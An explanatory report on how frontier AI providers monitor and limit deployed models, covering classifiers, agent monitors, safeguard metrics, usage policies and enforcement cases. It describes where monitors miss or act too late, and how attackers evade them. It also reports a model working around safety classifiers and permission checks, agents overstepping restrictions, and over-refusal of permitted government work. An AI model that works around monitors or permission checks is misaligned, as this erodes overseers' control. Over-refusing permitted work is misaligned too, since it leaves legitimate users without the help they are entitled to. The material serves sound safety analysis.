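# Monitoring and Constraining Deployed Frontier AI Models: How the Tools Work and Where They Fall Short

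## How deployed models are watched and limited

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google, build these models and deploy them, or put them to use. Customers use the models through chat products or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. The companies' own staff use them too, often before release. Once a model is in use, someone may use it to cause harm, which is called misuse, or the model may act against what its developers or users intend, which is called misalignment. For example, a misaligned model might delete files nobody asked it to touch or get around a restriction to finish a task.

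A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or stop harm of either sort. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, describes its members' practice. Some of these safeguards change the model itself, by removing dangerous material from its training data or training it to refuse certain requests. The rest are put in place around a finished model: automated detection, rules about who may use it, limits on the tools and files it can reach, and human review of what the automated systems flag. Companies combine these measures because each has known weaknesses.

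### One request, out and back

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help find security flaws in a web server. The provider's usage policy, its written rules on what people may use the model for, already bars breaking into other people's systems. The request is tied to an account or an API key, so the provider can refuse it outright if it has suspended the account or if the account has used up its rate limit, a cap on how much one customer may send in a given period. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) lists twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or stopping the use of a model, and finds that the technical basis for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. By Ansari's analysis, that count holds only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to moderate capabilities.

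The provider may also be unable to tell from the account who is using the model. Many requests come through another firm's app, and the key then identifies the firm rather than the person typing. Anthropic lets those firms decide whether to pass along a scrambled identifier for each end user. Without one, the provider can see that someone using the app is asking about web servers, but any action it takes itself affects the whole app.

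The provider then records the request, usually keeping the text and account details for a time. Under a zero data retention contract, it does not keep the customer's prompts and outputs. Someone can review the log later, but logging does not by itself stop a request.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes how the company screens conversations while the model is running. First, a fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checks whether the conversation touches on biological and chemical risk or on cybersecurity. If it does, as a question about flaws in a web server would, the conversation goes to a slower model, which works out where the answer falls in a list of threats and blocks it if it belongs to a high-risk class. OpenAI also trained the main model to refuse some requests, and sets it to refuse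 a wider range for accounts the company considers higher-risk. For some higher-risk uses, a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its text, also checks for patterns that suggest harmful output is coming. If it finds them, the system holds the answer back while a separate check decides whether to release it.

A provider can use milder measures than blocking a request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that pass a flagged request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead, and the user is notified of the switch. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes an earlier technique that adds instructions to the model's prompt to steer its answer when a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malicious software.

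If the answer goes out anyway, the provider can still act on the account. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human review. The consequences range from extra monitoring to a ban. OpenAI may also invite the user to apply for trusted access, a program that gives vetted security researchers and life scientists more leeway. Anthropic condenses individual interactions into summaries and then analyses the summaries together, because an influence operation can consist of posts that each look unobjectionable.

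### An agent that works for hours

An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Suppose a company tells an agent to move its customer records to a new database and email the sales team afterwards. The job takes three hours and several hundred commands. If the provider checked only the final message, it would learn very little about what happened along the way.

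The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks, and its permissions determine which tools it may use. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands before they can run outside the sandbox, an arrangement OpenAI calls Auto-review. If the second model judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and returns an instruction not to try anything similar. A confirmation policy also requires the agent to ask the user before it makes a purchase or sends certain messages. Unlike Auto-review, which operates outside the agent, the confirmation policy is a set of instructions to the agent and works only as far as the agent follows them.

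OpenAI also uses a monitor, a model that reads another model's transcripts and flags suspicious conduct, throughout the agent's run. The monitor covers the agent's actions, the conversation and the chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts). It looks for signs that the agent has strayed from the user's instructions, for example by copying the customer records somewhere they do not belong. If it flags something serious, the system can automatically pause or end the job. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action before the job continues. In the API, the job stops, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security staff. For agents working inside OpenAI, a similar system pages employees who can halt them.

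This monitor runs alongside the agent and does not hold up each step, so it may flag an email only after the agent has sent it, when the provider can no longer recall it. A provider can withhold a chat answer until a check has finished. If the check runs alongside the model instead, *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, points out that the verdict may come after the user has read the answer.

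Longer jobs are harder to check because permissions can change partway through. OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents launched in September 2026, handle recurring work and follow up on their own initiative, and a user may withdraw a permission during a task. Any check on such an agent has to account for its current permissions as well as those the user granted at the start.

### Why a tool built for one problem may miss the other

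OpenAI plans for misuse and misalignment as separate routes to harm, and the database job shows why. Misuse filters look for dangerous subjects and suspicious customers, but here an honest customer has asked for an ordinary task, moving customer records. If the agent deletes the old database before checking the new copy, a topic classifier won't detect the mistake, and banning the account would punish the customer who was harmed.

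A misalignment monitor compares what an agent does with what the user asked for, so it can miss misuse if it checks nothing else. When a criminal tells an agent to break into a server and the agent obeys, its actions match its instructions, and there is no mismatch to flag.

Trained refusal is a reasonable defence against misuse, because the threat comes from the user rather than the model. It is less reliable against misalignment, because it depends on the same training that is assumed to have partly failed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment as the primary lever against misaligned behaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. Where the training fails, preventing harm depends on monitoring and the sandbox.

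Some cases don't fit either description neatly. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The attacker is not the account holder, and the agent acts against its user's wishes because it follows the attacker's instructions. Sandboxes and permissions help in all of these cases because they restrict what an agent can do, regardless of why it does it.

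### Four measures of a safeguard

People who discuss how well a safeguard works often run four numbers together.

Coverage is the share of a model's activity that the safeguard examines. If a provider's agents carry out 1,000 tasks in a day and the monitor reads 800 of them, coverage is 80%. A product's design can create gaps. For example, OpenAI does not apply its misalignment monitor to Astra in Chat Completions, one of its programming interfaces, because, according to OpenAI, the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there.

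Recall is the share of harmful cases that a safeguard flags, counting only the cases it examines. If a monitor reads 10 harmful tasks and flags 7 of them, its recall is 70%.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a safeguard wrongly flags. A classifier that flags 5 out of 500 harmless conversations has a false-positive rate of 1%.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. If reviewers check 40 flagged cases and find that 10 are harmful, precision is 25%.

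A classifier gives each case a score, and the provider chooses the threshold at which it will act. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones, so recall and the false-positive rate tend to rise together. Precision also depends on how common harm is. The same classifier can look precise on a test set where half the examples are attacks and imprecise on live traffic, where nearly all cases are harmless.

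### The chance of stopping a harmful act

None of these numbers alone gives the figure one would most like to have, the chance that the provider stops a harmful act. Where a person reviews flags before anyone acts on them, four things have to happen in turn:

$$P(\text{stopped}) = \text{coverage} \times \text{recall} \times P(\text{reviewer confirms}) \times P(\text{action comes in time})$$

Each factor is conditional on the previous step. Recall applies only to acts the safeguard examined, confirmation only to harmful acts it flagged, and timeliness only to flags a reviewer confirmed.

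With invented figures of 90%, 80%, 90% and 50%, the product is about 32%, so roughly two in three harmful acts go through even though three of the four rates are at least 80%. Raising recall from 80% to 99% lifts the total to 40%, while raising the chance of timely action from 50% to 90% lifts it to 58%. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so a provider that examines 60% of harmful acts will stop at most 60% of them, however good its classifier is.

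The conditions are easy to violate when filling in the numbers. Coverage here means the share of *harmful* acts that the safeguard examines. If people with bad intentions move to an unmonitored interface, a safeguard that examines 90% of all traffic could examine a much smaller share of the harmful acts. The later factors can also fail where the earlier ones hold. For example, some requests to Astra arrive through the API without a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI's system still monitors them and can send alerts, but it cannot link them into one history or pause the conversation automatically, so timely action depends on whether the customer's staff respond.

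When a classifier blocks automatically, no reviewer has to confirm anything, so the third factor becomes one. The fourth comes close to one if the check finishes before the answer goes out. The burden falls instead on harmless users, since every false positive now interrupts one of them.

Stacking safeguards helps to the extent that they fail on different cases. Two layers that each stop 80% of harmful acts let 4% through if their failures are independent, and 20% if both miss the same acts. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers for this reason.

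The formula also describes a single act, but some harms require many. OpenAI supposes that someone trying to build a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help, so it worries less about any one answer that slips past one layer. If each attempt has a 32% chance of being caught, ten independent attempts would all get through only about 2% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that worked once will often work again, so the true figure is presumably higher. Nor does this reasoning apply to harms that take only one step, such as an agent wiping a database.

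### Why observation is hard

The first obstacle is volume. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and every check uses computing power. OpenAI describes the cost of its misalignment monitoring for Astra as significant. Developers usually save computing power by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the first check flags. The whole system therefore can't catch anything the first check misses.

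Harmful events are also rare. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, along with a few related lapses, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. When events are this rare, false flags can far outnumber real ones even if the false-positive rate is low. The figure includes only the cases the monitoring caught, and a company can't calculate recall on live traffic without knowing how many cases it missed.

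The text of a request cannot establish who is asking or why. The administrator of a web server and someone trying to break into it might type the same sentence. Anthropic makes the same point about advanced work in cybersecurity and biology, where a query that helps a professional could be dangerous in other hands. Providers therefore turn to identity checks and trusted access. A patient attacker can also split a project into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions and accounts.

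To catch some kinds of misuse, a provider has to keep records and connect them, which raises privacy concerns. Anthropic began to require 30-day retention with Claude Fable 5, and many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise. The records can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, while Anthropic's automated systems scan them for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer's own staff. This addresses banks' objection to outsiders reading their files, but it also means that the customer's employees, rather than the provider's, confirm or dismiss each flag.

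## Usage policies and whether they bind

Reviewers confirm or dismiss flags by checking them against the provider's usage policy, which defines what counts as a violation. The policy is part of the contract the customer accepts, so breaking it gives the provider grounds to restrict or end the customer's access. Under the rules in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a user who keeps asking for forbidden content may get a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban.

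A usage policy is a contract, so it has no direct effect on what the model will do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin in a dispute described below, treats the usage policy as one of three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude, alongside training and real-time detection. Some rules exist in all three layers, but the layers match only loosely. A company can rewrite its policy in an afternoon, while changing what a model refuses usually requires new training, instructions or classifiers.

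A model may refuse uses that the policy allows and help with uses that it prohibits. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A model asked for fifty cheerful restaurant reviews will probably write them, although posting them under fifty invented names would break any provider's rules on deception.

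### Rules a transcript can and cannot settle

The large providers forbid many of the same things. For example, OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, Anthropic's of September 2025 and Google's of December 2024 all prohibit sexual content involving children and help with malicious hacking. They differ more in how they treat legitimate but risky work. OpenAI bars tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and automated high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing and employment without human review. For several consumer-facing uses, Anthropic requires a qualified professional to check the output and the business to disclose that it is using AI. Google asks for human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights in high-risk fields. It may also make exceptions to its policy for educational, documentary, scientific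 or artistic purposes.

A provider cannot check most of those conditions by reading a conversation. If an insurer asks a model to assess a claim, the request looks the same whether or not an employee reads the answer before the insurer rejects the claim. Rules about plainly dangerous subjects can have the same problem, as in the earlier example of a question about a web server's flaws.

| Rule | What a transcript can show | What depends on outside facts |
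|---|---|---|
| No malicious hacking | The code, and any target the user names | Whether the target's owner gave permission |
| No high-stakes decisions without human review | That the model scored a job applicant | Whether anyone at the firm checked the score |
| No sexualised images of real people without consent | The photo and the requested edit | Who the person is and whether they agreed |
| No mass surveillance | A request to match names with locations | How many people the customer tracks, and on what authority |

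Providers can check some rules without reading conversations. OpenAI lets people build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and connect them to outside services through add-ons called Actions. It forbids Actions from collecting sensitive information such as passwords. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 4,592 Actions, using a language model to classify the data each one collected, and found that several collected passwords or other prohibited information. Only 5.8% of the Actions had privacy policies that clearly disclosed what they collected.

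### Violations in the GPT Store

Critics can reasonably suspect that usage policies have no effect in practice. OpenAI's GPT Store, which opened in January 2024, offers a way to test this on a large scale. The store is a marketplace for GPTs, which anyone can build by giving ChatGPT instructions, files and tools. OpenAI uses automated systems, human reviewers and user reports to find GPTs that break its rules.

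In *GPTracker* (2025), Shen, Shen and colleagues tried to count the ones that remained. The store's front page displayed only about 200 GPTs, so the researchers searched for each of 10,000 common English words every two weeks. Between March and October 2024 they collected 755,297 GPTs.

They then had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, read each GPT's name, description and suggested opening prompts and score how likely it was to fall into each of 11 forbidden categories, including fraud, malware and hate speech. To choose a cut-off, two of the researchers labelled 459 examples by hand. At the chosen cut-off of 0.70, the model had a precision of 74% and a recall of 83% on those examples. The cut-off left 3,166 GPTs. Two researchers read all of them and kept only the 2,051 that both judged to be violations, which came from 1,634 builders.

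That is about 0.27% of the GPTs in the collection, and the true share is probably higher. The 459 labelled examples all had scores of at least 0.5, so the 83% recall leaves out any violations that the model scored lower. The two readers agreed on about 86% of cases, and the researchers dropped the rest. They also left out legal, financial and health advice, because they found OpenAI's guidelines on those subjects increasingly unclear. Violations in these areas often depend on who reviews the advice, so they would have been hard to count from descriptions anyway.

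An earlier study, *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), examined 1,000 GPTs, and Shen and colleagues report that its manual review found eight violations. That rate of 0.8% is three times as high, but eight cases are too few for a firm estimate. The earlier study also selected GPTs with extensive usage data, which most GPTs in the store lack.

The violations Shen and colleagues found varied in seriousness. The largest category was illegal activity, with 710 GPTs, followed by fraud, with 544. Many GPTs in the fraud category offered to disguise AI-written text, as did the most popular violator, which had around 300,000 conversations. Others offered betting tips or help with hacking. A GPT with a forbidden description did not always give forbidden answers, because the underlying model could still refuse. When the researchers tested 1,314 of these GPTs, those that used outside services tended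 to answer more of the inappropriate prompts than those that relied on ChatGPT alone.

Reading descriptions cannot catch builders who lie in them, so the researchers also scanned the web addresses shown on all the GPTs. They found 446 GPTs displaying addresses that security tools rated as malicious, most often for phishing. Some of these GPTs posed as ordinary services such as trading platforms, and they had passed OpenAI's review.

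Enforcement changed what the store offered. On September 11, 2024, the researchers reported 1,804 violating GPTs to OpenAI, and by September 25, 1,316 (73%) were gone. Removals had been steady until then, and this was the largest spike in the data, so the report very likely caused it. The results also reflect badly on earlier enforcement. OpenAI already had the authority to remove these GPTs, most of which advertised the violation in their own names or descriptions, and a small academic team had found them with a cheap model and two readers.

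It is harder to tell whether removal deterred the builders. Shen and colleagues found only five builders who put up a new violating GPT after losing an old one, including one who republished a GPT under nearly the same name. But their data ended four weeks after the big removal, and because they counted each account as a separate builder, they would have missed anyone who came back under a new account.

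### Grok and images of real people

OpenAI was slow to apply its rules to other people's products in the GPT Store, whereas xAI's own chatbot, Grok, produced material that xAI's rules prohibited. Around the start of January 2026, users were asking Grok, which is built into the social network X, to edit photos of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed or in revealing clothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly on X. xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people.

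X first limited image generation through Grok's account on the network to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that it had blocked the account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying subscribers. Journalists who tested Grok in the following weeks still obtained sexualised images of real people, in some cases after telling it that the person had not consented. A transcript does not normally show whether someone has consented, but in those cases it did, so a lack of information cannot explain the failure.

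Governments had begun to act before the mid-January announcement. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X. The European Commission opened its own later that month. X's written rules had been in place throughout, but it tightened controls on the product only after a public outcry and under growing pressure from regulators. Outside pressure probably did more than the policy to bring about the change.

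### A customer the provider cannot watch

X could see what Grok was producing, but Anthropic could not see what its models were producing for the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Since March 2025 the Department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Those companies had accepted a usage policy that was looser than the commercial one. It allowed uses such as the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

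Judge Lin described this policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. The company cannot see the Department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic also cannot alter a model or shut it down once the Department has deployed it. It would learn of a violation only if someone told it or the press reported it.

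In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk and bar military contractors from doing business with it.

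Anthropic based its case partly on what its models could do. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule them out. Amodei accepted that the Department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

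The Department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On that account, the dispute was about who decides how the model may be used. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the prohibitions, which a military would understandably find unworkable. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation.

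That fear grew after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeals ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny, cites media reports in the court record that identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the executive's question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation, and Judge Lin noted that Michael did not identify anything the company had done to prevent that use.

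Nobody could enforce the two prohibitions by technical means, but Anthropic lost a major customer over them and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. There is much less evidence that the prohibitions changed what the military did. Judge Lin's account of the facts mentions no operation that they prevented. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. A usage policy covers only one provider's models, so a customer who leaves can pursue the same use with another's.

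### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have split. On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin set aside the designation under the older law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, though she wrote that the Department was free to choose its own AI vendor.

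The America First Policy Institute sided with the Department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the institute argued that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took a view closer to Thayer's. On September 25 it upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential.

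Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, but according to Bot Mutiny, the majority reasoned that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department will need new versions. A limit that is only contractual today could therefore be trained into the next model. The Department has some protection against that. Judge Lin found that the Department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision, before approving it for use. These tests might still miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

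The appeals judges also disagreed about whether motive matters. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" as requiring deception or subversion, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforces restrictions on how a customer may use its product.

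On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

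For now the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That company could still write limits into a military contract, but would have a strong reason to drop them if the Department objected.

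## Accounts, identity checks and rate limits

A provider enforces its usage policy mainly by acting on accounts, but an account does not reliably identify a person. One person can open dozens of accounts, and anyone who steals a password can use someone else's.

### Working out who is behind an account

At sign-up, a user usually gives the provider an email address and sometimes a phone number. Paying customers also give a card and a billing name. Each request includes an IP address, which gives a rough location, and some details of the device or software that sent it. None of this proves who someone is, but the provider can compare it across accounts to find those that probably have the same owner, such as forty accounts that share one card.

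These traces can help identify users. In one case described in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, a Chinese AI company. Users also reveal details about themselves in conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, describes a researcher cataloguing animal venoms. Anthropic learned from information the researcher had shared with Claude that a state was supporting the work.

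Identity verification typically requires a government document. Anthropic does not ask every user for one, but it can require verification when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale of Claude or use from countries it does not serve, including China, Russia and Iran. It bans accounts that fail verification.

All of these signals identify the owner of an account, who may not be the person using it. An API key works much like a password, so someone who steals one can send requests that appear to come from the real customer, who is also billed for them. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Verifying the key owners' identities would not have exposed the attacker, because the owners were genuine customers.

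### What a rate limit counts

A rate limit usually caps requests, tokens or both, per minute or per day, and a provider may also cap monthly spending. The rate limit normally applies to an account or organisation rather than a person. Providers use these limits largely to share out computing power and control costs, so any safety benefit is partly a by-product.

Rate limits can slow harms that need volume, such as spam. A China-based app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps, which exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. At 1,000 messages a day, a single account would have needed more than six years to produce that many, but the studio had many accounts.

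Rate limits do little against harms that need only a few requests. One customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The research had both legitimate and dangerous uses, but the case shows how quickly substantial expert work can be done. Agents shorten the time further. One criminal group went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A limit low enough to interrupt such an attack would also interrupt ordinary programmers, whose coding agents may send hundreds of requests in an afternoon.

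### The copying campaigns

Copying a model's abilities ought to be a good case for rate limits, because it takes an enormous number of requests. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic does not allow rivals to do this covertly with Claude. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That works out as

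$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000}{24{,}000} \approx 670 \text{ exchanges per account}$$

over the whole of the campaigns. Anthropic did not say how long they lasted. Spread over a month, 670 exchanges would be about 22 a day, and even squeezed into a week they would be fewer than 100 a day. A per-account limit tight enough to stop that would hit a great many paying customers first.

The average hides large differences between the companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Even if Moonshot's "hundreds" of accounts numbered 999, they averaged about 3,400 exchanges each. Anthropic's September report gives dates for several later campaigns, so their daily rates can be estimated.

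| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | Up to about 860 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying its own customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

Alibaba's peak comes to one exchange every 100 seconds around the clock, which is heavy use but plausible for a business that has automated some of its work. Six requests a day would not stand out.

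Someone who wants $V$ exchanges a day under a cap of $L$ per account needs $V/L$ accounts. If each account costs $c$ to obtain, the total cost is

$$\text{cost} = c \times \frac{V}{L}$$

Halving the cap therefore doubles the copier's costs, but that matters only if accounts are expensive, and at present they seem to be cheap. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes hacking groups linked to China that used or tried to use automated tools to register accounts in bulk or pool them across providers. Identity checks could make rate limits more effective by raising $c$.

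### Treating many accounts as one customer

Since each account can look ordinary, the provider has to identify the group. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. The prompts also revealed the campaigns, but only when seen in bulk. Anyone might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but Anthropic saw variations on this request tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and could corroborate the link.

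Once a provider has linked the accounts, it can ban them together, but this has had mixed results. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but MiniMax had already made its 13 million exchanges by the time of the February disclosure. Anthropic later banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it tied to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba alone, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. Better detection may explain some of that increase, but the measures announced in February did not end the copying.

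OpenAI and Google have been targeted as well as Anthropic. OpenAI identified more than 15,000 accounts involved in an attempt to copy the model behind ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Google reported a cluster of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, according to the technology site TechInformed.

Linking accounts can also group harmless activity with abuse. One network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts carried unrelated customers' requests alongside the copying. In another case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russia-based team building software for attack drones and found that eight contained only ordinary freelance work. Outsiders cannot check most of these links, because the evidence is private account data. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but it is accusing competitors, and it used the February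 disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

### How Anthropic noticed an espionage campaign

The copying campaigns stood out because they were repetitive. A hacking operation may be much more varied, and its individual steps can resemble legitimate security testing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

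The operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at several per second, which helped convince investigators that Claude was doing most of the work without human help. Speed alone would be a poor warning sign, since honest customers also run fast agents.

Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. It did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long it ran undetected. It also did not say how many of the break-ins happened before detection and how many during the investigation. The bans may have come too late for some victims. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, who could presumably stay inside a victim's network without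 using Claude.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it after human review. About eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police alleged that the account's owner, an 18-year-old, had killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had not told the police about the account.

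O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After reviewing the account, OpenAI concluded that it broke the rules, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral to the police. The company had detected the violation and enforced its usage policy, but banning someone from ChatGPT does not stop them from carrying out violence by other means.

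The ban did not fully keep the suspect off OpenAI's service either. OpenAI has a system to detect banned users who open new accounts, but it missed the suspect's second account. The company found that account only after the suspect's name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary did not say when the account was opened or what it contained, so it is unclear whether finding it earlier would have revealed a more specific threat.

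OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. It now recognises that a user may pose an imminent risk without having discussed a target, a method and a time with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI had made some of these changes several months before the letter. It also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence.

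A lower threshold should catch more people who are planning violence, but it will also send the police more conversations from people who are angry, unwell or writing fiction. O'Leary gave no figures for either group. The letter doesn't show whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, since that depends on what the police would have done with it.

### What threat reports count

Companies' threat reports about the misuse they have stopped are among the main public sources on how account enforcement works, but they are hard to compare. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025, while many of its 2026 reports cover only one or two operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China, but doesn't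 give the number of accounts or how long it took to find them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a single cluster that promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel. Google said in its May report that it disables malicious accounts, but did not give a total.

Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but does not say how many broke the usage policy and how many broke other rules, such as the ban on use from unsupported countries. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a narrower Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The study covers only users Anthropic caught, and those it missed may have behaved differently.

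Individual cases give some idea of how long misuse can continue. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks. In another, a researcher in an unsupported region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu, although Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to its weakest models. An average of such durations would probably be too low, because it would leave out operations that no one has discovered.

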